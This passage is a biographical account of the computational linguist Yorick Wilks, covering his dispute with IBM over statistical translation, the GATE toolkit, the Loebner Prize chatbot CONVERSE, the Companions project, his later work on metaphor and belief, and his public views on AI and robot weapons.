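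The three authors extended the method to mistaken identity and metaphor. If enemy radar shows two ships as one, a program that reasons about the enemy's plans has to represent a ship that doesn't exist and decide what the enemy believes about it. VIEWGEN would do this by merging its beliefs about the two real ships. For a metaphor that treats an atom as a billiard ball, it would push beliefs about billiard balls into the space for atoms, again blocking contradictions.

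Wilks conceded in 2008 that the work had not been successful "in terms of take-up". Several of his students had built versions of VIEWGEN and connected them to dialogue programs, but no major application had shown that a conversation program needed it. He also admitted that the treatment of metaphor and identity might have been fanciful, and that he and his colleagues had never fully used it in working programs.

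### Stone soup: the dispute with IBM

While Wilks was in New Mexico, a group at IBM began translating between French and English using almost none of the methods he had spent twenty years developing. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) outlined a method that learned from large collections of texts paired with their translations. It led to a system called CANDIDE.

As *Whether Something Works*, a historical essay on the episode, explains, IBM treated a French sentence as an English one that had been garbled in transmission. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that gives the largest value of

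P(E) × P(F | E)

The first term, which favours good English, is the probability that someone would write E. The program estimated it from three-word sequences, called trigrams, which show how likely a word is to follow the two before it. The second term, which favours faithfulness to the French, is the probability that E would be translated as F. The program estimated this from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

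In *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), Wilks attacked the claim that IBM's CANDIDE system translated by statistics alone. The title refers to a folk tale about a traveller who says his stone makes soup from water, then persuades his hosts to add a ham bone and other ingredients until the pot holds real soup. Wilks thought IBM's equation was the stone. By his account, the purely statistical system had stuck at about 40% of sentences acceptably translated, and IBM had then added tables of word forms, labels for word senses and other linguistic information to improve it. In 2008 he recalled CANDIDE's success rate as about 50%.

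His description of the additions was fair. In *Candide*, IBM's own statement of the project's goals, DellaPietra and DellaPietra wrote that they wanted to combine statistics with linguistic knowledge provided by human experts. Wilks also reported that in tests run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, CANDIDE did well but significantly worse than the older, hand-built SYSTRAN on texts new to both.

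Wilks had a stake in the debate, because DARPA was also paying his laboratory, together with Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, to build PANGLOSS, a competing translation system that did not use statistical methods. He later said that his critical papers were "not totally unconnected" to this.

Wilks predicted that purely statistical translation would reach a ceiling. A model that processes three words at a time cannot capture connections between words further apart. He returned to his old example of soldiers firing at women, and could not imagine how a serious statistical method would work out which of them fell. He admitted that with enough text, statistics could in principle cover any phenomenon. If a program could use sequences of 75,000 words, he wrote, generating whole novels would be trivial, but three words seemed to be the practical limit. His objection was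 reasonable for the machines of 1994, but his forecast was poor, as large language models now predict each word from contexts longer than 75,000 words.

Even in 1994 Wilks thought IBM had done the field a service. He and others had given too little thought to acquiring dictionaries and rules automatically, and he called IBM's work a real criticism of how some of them had spent the previous twenty years. He also admitted he feared that the senses, rules and representations he cared about might be "just fluff", with no connection to how language works.

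His opposition soon weakened. In *Some notes on the state of the art*, Wilks (1994) repeated his objections and then declared that all this was in the past. In 1996 he compared the effect of IBM's claims to the fall of an intellectual Berlin Wall, and thought that researchers like himself should perhaps have been more positive. By 2008 he had withdrawn his objections, saying that IBM "was of course right" and that everyone else in the field had everything to learn from it.

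In 2007, the editors of his selected papers had defended him more strongly, arguing that statistical translation had gradually taken in richer linguistic structures, as he had said it would need to. That was a fair reading at the time. But Wilks's own verdict has held up better, because translation has since moved to neural networks, which learn from text without anyone writing such structures for them.

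### From deep analysis to information extraction

Wilks changed his mind about his methods at about the same time. He told Mori that he had always argued for deep analysis of language, but "suddenly the wind changed" when that approach failed to produce the results he had hoped for. DARPA was funding information extraction, which pulls specified facts out of text by fairly shallow pattern matching. The New Mexico laboratory won one of the few contracts in DARPA's Tipster programme and, by Wilks's account, produced one of the first successful extraction programs.

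A news story that Wilks used against IBM shows both the appeal and the difficulty of the method. In 1982 *The Times* reported that a Spanish priest had been charged in Lisbon with trying to murder the Pope. An extraction program might have to fill in a form with the attacker, target, weapon and place. It can ignore most of the story, and a pattern such as "armed with a" followed by a noun will find the bayonet. But the story describes the attacker in five ways, including "a man armed with a bayonet" and "the Spaniard", and the program must recognise that all five refer to the same person.

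Wilks compared this kind of reading to listening at a noisy cocktail party, where people can follow most of what they hear without thinking much about it. He still believed that some tasks needed deep analysis. In 2008 he pointed out that his early programs had matched fairly superficial patterns against pieces of text, and he chose to see his 1964 memorandum on templates as an early wish to do information extraction. He credited Naomi Sager, who had worked on medical texts at New York University, with doing it first. Both methods fill slots in a fixed pattern, but his templates were meant to capture the gist of any text, while an extraction program looks for a few facts chosen in advance.

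### Sheffield and GATE

Wilks returned to Britain in 1993. He had been through a difficult divorce and did not want to stay in the same town. Tait and colleagues add that the New Mexico laboratory could not find the money to continue at the same level. A friend took it over, but it later closed. Wilks blamed the closure on changes in American funding.

Wilks became professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield and founded a natural language processing group, hiring Robert Gaizauskas and Mark Hepple within months. The group eventually had well over 50 staff and doctoral students. He headed the computer science department from 1998 to 2002. According to the university, the department had previously focused mainly on teaching, and its research reputation rose quickly under him. The university also reports that Wilks missed a national meeting of more than 100 speech and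 language researchers because his canal barge had broken down, and that the funding official who organised it said it would have been an entirely different meeting with him there.

With Gaizauskas and Hamish Cunningham, Wilks created GATE, the General Architecture for Text Engineering, a free software toolkit for processing text. Most language programs start with the same steps, such as dividing text into words, labelling nouns and verbs, and finding the names of people and places. GATE, which had information extraction at its core, provided these steps as separate modules that researchers could combine, replace or add to, so a laboratory could work on one problem without first building everything else. Wilks often complained that researchers in his field ignored earlier work and found it hard to share software, and GATE addressed the second problem.

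He thought it spread because anyone could use it for free. In 2019 he told Mori that people had downloaded it "thousands and thousands of times" and that it had its own tutorials. In 2023 Tait and colleagues still described it as widely used, though two of the three worked at Sheffield and Gaizauskas had helped create it.

### Word senses and the Semantic Web

At Sheffield, Wilks also returned to word-sense disambiguation, the subject of his thesis, this time with machine learning. His doctoral student Mark Stevenson combined several sources of knowledge to choose between a word's senses, whereas Wilks's first programs had relied on formulas alone.

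By then some researchers claimed that the problem was largely solved, and others that it could not be solved because no one had defined it properly. In a 1997 paper, "Senses and Texts", Wilks replied that both sides relied on a notion of "word sense" that they had not adequately defined. A word has a definite number of senses only relative to a particular dictionary, as he had argued in *Mind* in 1971. He added that a good program has to cope with uses that no dictionary lists.

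This view of meaning also shaped his argument about the Semantic Web, a plan by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, to make the web's content usable by computers as well as people. One of its basic formats, RDF, stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, is the capital of, France). Berners-Lee thought that trusted databases would determine what the terms meant, and that research on language processing was irrelevant.

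Wilks disagreed on both points. He compared Berners-Lee's view to that of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that scientists know what some words really mean and ordinary speakers do not. Molybdenum and aluminium look alike, but a scientist can tell them apart by their atomic weights. Wilks followed Wittgenstein in holding that the users of a language decide what its words mean, and he therefore accepted that the two names are synonyms for the general public. That conclusion is hard to believe, since a customer who ordered aluminium and received molybdenum would think the supplier had made a mistake, even if they could not tell the metals apart.

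His practical argument was stronger. The web already consisted of text, and he thought it inconceivable that anyone would start again from nothing. Programs would have to add the new codes to existing pages, which was information extraction on a large scale. Deriving the codes from text would also help keep their meanings stable. Wilks cited Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge in logic, whose basic terms had changed meaning over the years though the system had no way to record the changes.

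Spärck Jones rejected the idea of recoding content, and held that one of the great discoveries of research on text search was to take "words as they stand". Wilks acknowledged the disagreement. He saw the Semantic Web as the first real chance to test semantic coding on a large scale, and in 2008 he expected an answer fairly soon.

### PARRY, CONVERSE and the Loebner Prize

In the late 1990s David Levy, a chess master who ran a company making chess machines, offered to pay for a team at Sheffield to win the Loebner Prize. In this annual competition, judges typed messages to hidden partners and tried to decide which were people and which were programs. According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), the most human-like program each year would win a bronze medal and a cash prize, and the first one that judges could not distinguish from a person would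 win $100,000 and a gold medal.

Wilks based his design on his memories of PARRY, the program that Kenneth Colby's team had built down the corridor at Stanford. As Wilks and Catizone describe in *Human-Computer Conversation*, PARRY had no grammar and almost no knowledge of the world. It produced replies by comparing whatever the user typed with about 6,000 patterns. Whenever possible, its replies brought up grievances about the Mafia and racetrack bookmakers. When Colby asked psychiatrists to compare its replies with those of real paranoid patients, they could not tell the two apart. Simulating a paranoid patient made this easier, because a reply that missed the point could pass for a symptom. McCarthy refused to call the program artificial intelligence, complaining that it didn't even know who the president was. Wilks thought PARRY's strength was that it had something to say, whereas the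 better-known ELIZA mostly reacted to the user.

The Sheffield program, CONVERSE, played Catherine, an Englishwoman living in New York. Wilks and Catizone describe her as a 26-year-old magazine editor, but in 2008 Wilks remembered her as a 34-year-old journalist. The program had scripts on about 80 topics, including crime, religion, abortion and *The Simpsons*. Where possible it ended its turn with a question, which kept the conversation on the script. A second part of the program was designed to interpret and answer what the judge said, using a database of facts about Catherine, a thesaurus and a large dictionary of names. Adjustable weights determined which part took control. The team also studied transcripts of earlier competitions to learn what judges tended to ask.

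The night before the 1997 competition, they added a news item about the actress Ellen DeGeneres and her partner at a White House party with President Clinton. Wilks thought this probably won the prize, because the judges would not expect a program to know about it. He also told Mori that the program typed slowly and made spelling mistakes. CONVERSE narrowly beat an Australian entry that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

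The published transcript shows how the method worked. Catherine asks a judge called Elliott whether he saw the story, and they discuss Clinton for most of the next ten minutes. Elliott says the country could have a more honest leader and that Hillary Clinton will be found guilty of something. Catherine then asks how he actually feels about Clinton, although he has been telling her for several minutes. Her questions are lively, but many of them would fit almost any answer.

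CONVERSE won the prize as the most convincing program entered that year, but this did not show that it could pass for a person or that it had much understanding. Wilks said the machines never beat the people, although very occasionally one did better than "the stupidest person". He also called CONVERSE too unwilling to change the subject. He and Catizone thought it remarkable that programs had only just returned to PARRY's level after nearly thirty years of theoretical work.

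CONVERSE's developers hoped to add VIEWGEN so that the program could keep track of what the other person believed. In 2008 Wilks was still waiting for a conversation program that did this on a large scale, but by then he was working on dialogue through the Companions project.

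## Oxford and Florida, 2003–2023: artificial companions, honours and public views on AI

Wilks moved from Sheffield to Oxford gradually. Tait and colleagues date the start to 2002, when he stepped down as head of department and took a sabbatical at the Oxford Internet Institute. He then retired from Sheffield in stages while living in Oxford. The institute's page *Professor Yorick Wilks* lists his first post there as a visiting fellowship in September 2003. He was a senior research fellow from 2007 to 2010 and then a research associate until November 2019.

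The institute was only two years old in 2003 and studied the internet mainly through sociology, law and politics. Wilks told Mori that he helped it become more technical. *In Memory of Professor Yorick Wilks*, by his colleagues Dutton and Nash (2023), describes how he would apologise to social scientists for telling them what they already knew, then explain new developments in computing that they usually didn't know about.

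### A companion for people living alone

Wilks now wanted what he called an artificial companion, a program that would stay with one person for years, remember their life and act for them. CONVERSE, the program that won the Loebner Prize, only had to keep a judge talking for a few minutes. He first had lonely old people in mind, and he thought they would not be hard to please because people had grown attached to Tamagotchis, egg-shaped electronic pets that could not talk.

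He also wanted the companion to order food, call taxis and fill in tax and welfare forms. Governments were moving their services online, and he estimated that a tenth of the population could not use the internet. The companion would belong to its user rather than to the state or a company, so personal information would be safe.

The European Commission funded the idea as the Companions project, which Sheffield coordinated. *Virtual companions making interaction more social*, a summary on CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, gives the funding as more than €10 million and lists participants from seven European countries and the United States. The University of Oxford's *COMPANIONS* page lists 14 partners and gives the project's dates as November 2006 to October 2010. Wilks remembered about 12 sites and €15 million. The official description on CORDIS included a prediction that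 up to 40% of people in advanced societies would live alone within 20 years, and that only half of them would be old.

### The Senior Companion

One of the first two prototypes, the Senior Companion, talked with older people about their photographs. Wilks, Catizone and colleagues explain how it worked in *Demonstration of a prototype for a Conversational Companion for reminiscing about images* (2010). Roberta Catizone was Wilks's wife and a computational linguist at Sheffield.

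When the user loaded a photograph, the program located the faces so that it could ask about the person on the left or in the centre. Speech recognition software turned the user's answers into text. GATE, the Sheffield toolkit, then picked out names, places, dates and family relationships. The team gave it a list of about 40,000 first names, almost 800 terms for relationships and about 20 new extraction rules. The program applied information extraction to conversation, and most of what the user said needed no deeper analysis.

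The program stored the results as triples in RDF, the Semantic Web format. If a user called John said "Mary is my sister", it stored Mary as the sister of John. About 50 inference rules then derived further facts. If the program had also stored that Tom was Mary's son, one of these rules made John an uncle:

```
(Mary, sister of, John)
(Tom, son of, Mary)
(John, gender, male)
→ (John, uncle of, Tom)
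```

In a sample conversation about a holiday photograph, the user says that Octavia is his daughter, and the program replies that Octavia's sister is Zoe, whom it had stored as another daughter in an earlier session. The team used researchers' children as examples, and two of Wilks's daughters were named Octavia and Zoe.

The program could also look things up online. If the user said a photograph came from Paris, it searched travel websites, stored the Eiffel Tower as a sight, and used a template to ask whether the user had seen it. If it could not classify a topic, it sent the words to a search engine and assembled a reply from the top results. The team wanted to move beyond older programs that could use only the facts their makers had supplied.

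Scripts that the team called Dialogue Action Forms controlled the conversation. The program kept them in a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It could therefore put a new topic on top of the current one and return to the earlier topic afterwards. This let both the user and the program change the subject, which CONVERSE had tended not to do. The user could also ask for jokes or for news from the BBC.

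The sample conversation shows how limited the program's replies still were. After the user says that the photograph was taken in Tanzania, the program asks whether he has ever been to Zanzibar. When he says he has, it replies "Great place, I hope you saw the beaches". The program had used information about Zanzibar, but the remark would suit almost any tropical island. The program stored facts about its user's family, which CONVERSE did not need to do, but the published design included nothing like VIEWGEN's reasoning about what another person believes.

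Wilks and his colleagues had the larger aim of assembling a coherent story of the user's life from many such conversations, but said they had not yet done so. They also had trouble deciding how to measure success. Researchers usually tested dialogue programs on tasks such as booking a flight, where finishing quickly is good, but a chat about old photographs has no natural end. The team adapted a method that rates how appropriate each reply is, though their 2010 paper reports no scores from it.

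### The fitness rabbit

The second prototype encouraged people to exercise. Ståhl, Gambäck and colleagues (2009), in *A Mobile Health and Fitness Companion Demonstrator*, used a Nabaztag, a commercially available plastic rabbit with moving ears and four coloured lights. The user pressed a button on top of the rabbit to speak to it. In the morning the user and the rabbit agreed a plan for the day, covering travel to work, meals and exercise, and in the evening the rabbit asked what had happened.

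A handheld computer took over during exercise. It downloaded the plan, suggested an activity, and used GPS to track distance and pace. It showed a picture of the rabbit and spoke in the same voice so that the user would feel they were dealing with a single companion. The developers wanted to build something that took a lasting part in a person's life rather than a first-rate fitness coach, so the user had to be able to carry it around.

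The home system had a vocabulary of about 1,400 words and the mobile one about 100. In the published example, the user reports that his squash game was cancelled, that he went to the gym instead, and that he was too rushed to pack a lunch. The rabbit had stored the morning's plan, so it could ask about each item in turn. This use of memory was modest but useful, because the plan gave the conversation a purpose that small talk lacked.

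CORDIS also describes an English-language companion that judged the user's mood from their voice and words and chose an emotional tone for its reply, and another that spoke Czech. CORDIS predicted that companions would help to reduce depression among people living alone, but cited no trial showing this. The project showed that the parts could work together in a demonstration, but did not establish that a lonely person would want to talk to the companion for years.

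Wilks told Mori that he lost the project after a dispute with the European Commission, and that this was one reason he moved to Oxford. The dispute cannot explain why he began the move, since he had his first Oxford fellowship three years before the project started.

By his account, Wilks and his colleagues had almost agreed a contract with a company in Indiana for a companion that drivers could talk to in the car. Then the voice assistant Siri came out, and the company said it no longer needed them. Wilks thought this absurd, because Siri was still very primitive.

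At Oxford, Wilks wrote about what might happen to an artificial companion when its owner died. He had never asked his mother where she met his father, and if she had talked to a companion in old age, he might have been able to ask it. He had seen gravestones in Italy with small solar-powered videos of the dead, and thought a companion that knew enough about someone's life could let relatives keep talking to that person after death. He knew some people found this terrible, but he thought it was "quite fun".

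### Metaphor and belief in Florida

Oxford would not employ Wilks past the age of 70, even if he raised the money for his own salary, so he wrote to friends asking for a job. He turned down what he described as a sort of secret job with the US National Security Agency. Ken Ford, who ran the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), offered him a post there over lunch at the Reform Club in London. Wilks started in 2010 and helped set up a new group at the institute's branch in Ocala, in central Florida. He found it hard to recruit, because Americans did not want to move there and immigration rules made it difficult to hire Europeans.

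IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, was funding work on metaphor, partly to help analysts understand languages such as Farsi. This brought Wilks back to a problem from preference semantics. His early program relied on a violated preference to detect that "My car drinks gasoline" was unusual. If a dictionary already lists a sense of "drink" meaning "use up fuel", the sentence satisfies that sense's preferences and the program does not flag it.

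*Automatic Metaphor Detection using Large-Scale Lexical Resources and Conventional Metaphor Extraction* (Wilks, Galescu and colleagues, 2013) describes an experimental algorithm for finding conventional metaphors in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. In 2015 Wilks extended the argument to the ideas of the linguist George Lakoff, who held that many everyday expressions rest on general metaphors, such as treating an argument as a war. Wilks wanted researchers to derive lists of these general metaphors from evidence, with the help of preferences, rather than from intuition.

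The US Navy paid for work on belief after someone there read Wilks's earlier papers. His group built a system that analysed conversations among several people. *CUBISM* (2014) explains that the system combined analysis of meaning with analysis of social relations among the speakers. The eventual aim was to detect unusual changes in what the speakers believed about the world and one another.

Wilks told Mori that the group had found that a change in the emotional level of someone's language often came before a change in their beliefs. This would be useful because a program can detect emotion much more easily than belief. People seldom contradict themselves outright, and a subtle change of mind is hard to identify. But he gave no figures. *Target-focused Sentiment and Belief Extraction and Classification using CUBISM*, a later description of the group's software by Dalton, Wixted and colleagues,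 starts from the opposite order, in which beliefs shape feelings and feelings then predict behaviour. Both could be true at different points in a conversation, but without a published test the finding depends on Wilks's recollection. He did not think the Florida work was his best.

### Honours

In 2008 Wilks received the Lifetime Achievement Award of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Tait and colleagues note that three of its first seven winners, Wilks, Martin Kay and Karen Spärck Jones, had begun their careers at Masterman's small unit in Cambridge. That year the European Language Resources Association also gave him its Zampolli Prize, named after Antonio Zampolli, an Italian computational linguist he had known through Eurotra.

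The British Computer Society awarded him its Lovelace Medal in 2009 for his contributions to the meaning-based understanding of natural language. Tait and colleagues call it Britain's top computing award and say it was especially welcome because the country's computing establishment had long regarded his field as peripheral and suspect. He was also a fellow of the British Computer Society, the Association for Computing Machinery, and the European and American associations for artificial intelligence.

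### Explaining AI to the public

Gresham College in London, which offers public lectures, created a visiting professorship in artificial intelligence for Wilks. The college dates the post to 2018–2020, while Tait and colleagues date it to 2019–20. He delivered many of the lectures by video because of the Covid pandemic. In 2019 he published *Artificial Intelligence: Modern Magic or Dangerous Future?*, his first popular book. He had allowed four months to write it and finished in two.

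The publisher suggested the title, but it suited Wilks's view that the public both loved and distrusted the technology. He compared AI to atomic energy, which had brought great benefits and great dangers. He was an optimist because he thought AI would also provide the tools to correct the harm it did. His example was his old Sheffield group's work on detecting false news automatically. This is a reasonable example of such a tool, but someone has to choose to use it, and the companies that spread false news may have little reason to.

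He was more worried about voice assistants in homes and hotel rooms. He told Mori that Alexa was listening to guests' conversations, and that society was close to a form of Orwell's *1984*. He thought stronger laws were needed, and that Germany was ahead of Britain because Germans had better reason to fear the state. His own companion was meant to avoid this danger by belonging to its user. But his team had linked the Senior Companion to photograph collections on Facebook, which suggests that a useful companion would have been hard to keep separate from large companies.

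Wilks also thought that companions might become moral advisers. The historian Yuval Harari had warned that people would come to believe machines knew them better than they knew themselves. Wilks half agreed, but was not alarmed, since people had always taken advice from priests, spiritual directors and their mothers. He called a companion in this role a "moral orthosis", borrowing Ford's term for a device worn to support an ability the wearer already has. It would know its owner well and could explain the owner's behaviour to them.

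However, Wilks also said nobody knew why learning algorithms produced the answers they did. He hoped for devices that could explain both people and machines. Until they exist, a person who asks an AI adviser for its reasons may get an account that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

By 2019 Wilks thought companions were everywhere, and said he had been one of the first to use the word. Dutton and Nash call his digital companions one of the precursors of voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Assistant. But Wilks said Siri came out of a DARPA grant in California, so he seems to have anticipated such products more than influenced them.

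### Deep learning

By 2019 most AI research used deep learning, in which networks with many layers learn from large amounts of data. Wilks thought the results were impressive but narrow and fragile. The programs played Go well, but he did not trust them to recognise faces and thought the police were mistaken to use them. He also thought their success depended on researchers carefully choosing which features to look for, and that data alone taught a program nothing. On this one point he agreed with Chomsky.

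His favourite argument came from a lecture by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks showed the audience six pictures of people in steampunk dress, a style based on Victorian clothes and machinery, and six of people who were not. Most of the audience had never heard of steampunk but could immediately sort six new pictures. Brooks said that a deep learning system would need at least a million pictures. Wilks concluded that researchers would eventually have to return to methods that imitated how people learn.

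The charge of narrowness no longer holds, since a single large language model can now translate, write software and hold a conversation. Current models can learn a new category from a handful of examples, but only after training on far more text and pictures than any person sees. Brooks's point about how efficiently people learn therefore still has some force.

The progress since 2019 has come from deep learning itself, and not from the return to other methods that Wilks expected.

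### Robot weapons

Wilks disagreed about robot weapons with Noel Sharkey, a colleague from Sheffield who campaigned against them and lectured on the subject at the Pentagon and the United Nations. Sharkey argued that such weapons could not tell combatants from civilians and would kill the wrong people. Wilks replied that soldiers had always killed the wrong people, including women and children. He thought robots would be no worse, would be better with a little more research, and would keep a country's own soldiers out of danger.

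Wilks also suggested that automated war might end war itself. He argued that a cyberattack could disable a country in minutes without killing as many people as an atomic bomb would. He wanted Britain to stop building aircraft carriers and buy large numbers of small automated weapons. He said nobody would invade a country that could turn 10,000 armed Volkswagens loose on them.

Sharkey had the stronger case on civilians. The record of massacres shows that soldiers often break the rule against killing civilians, but not that a machine could follow it. The machine would have to recognise when someone is surrendering, or carrying a tool rather than a gun, and Wilks himself thought that current systems could not reliably recognise a face. A court can also try a soldier for murder, whereas a software fault could cause thousands of robots to make the same mistake with no one clearly responsible.

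The argument from deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the weapons are in the hands of what Wilks called "the goodies", which he admitted tends to mean people like us. An invader could buy 10,000 armed Volkswagens too. The attack he imagined, which shuts down hospitals and sewage works, would still kill people, though more slowly than a bomb.

### Last projects

In his last years Wilks returned to religion, an interest he had shared with the Epiphany Philosophers since the 1960s. In 2022 he won a grant for work on spiritual intelligence with several others, including Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury. Part of the project drew on Masterman's writing about religious language. The project also led to his final book, on AI and God, which Tait and colleagues described in 2023 as close to publication. It is unclear whether the book has since come out.

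In March 2023 he became director of artificial intelligence and a board member at WiredVibe, a company where he hoped to find commercial uses for his research. He died at home in Oxford on 14 April, aged 83. Dutton and Nash learned of his death from his family's announcement on his Facebook page. They thought this would have amused him, because he had once given a seminar at the institute on death and the internet.
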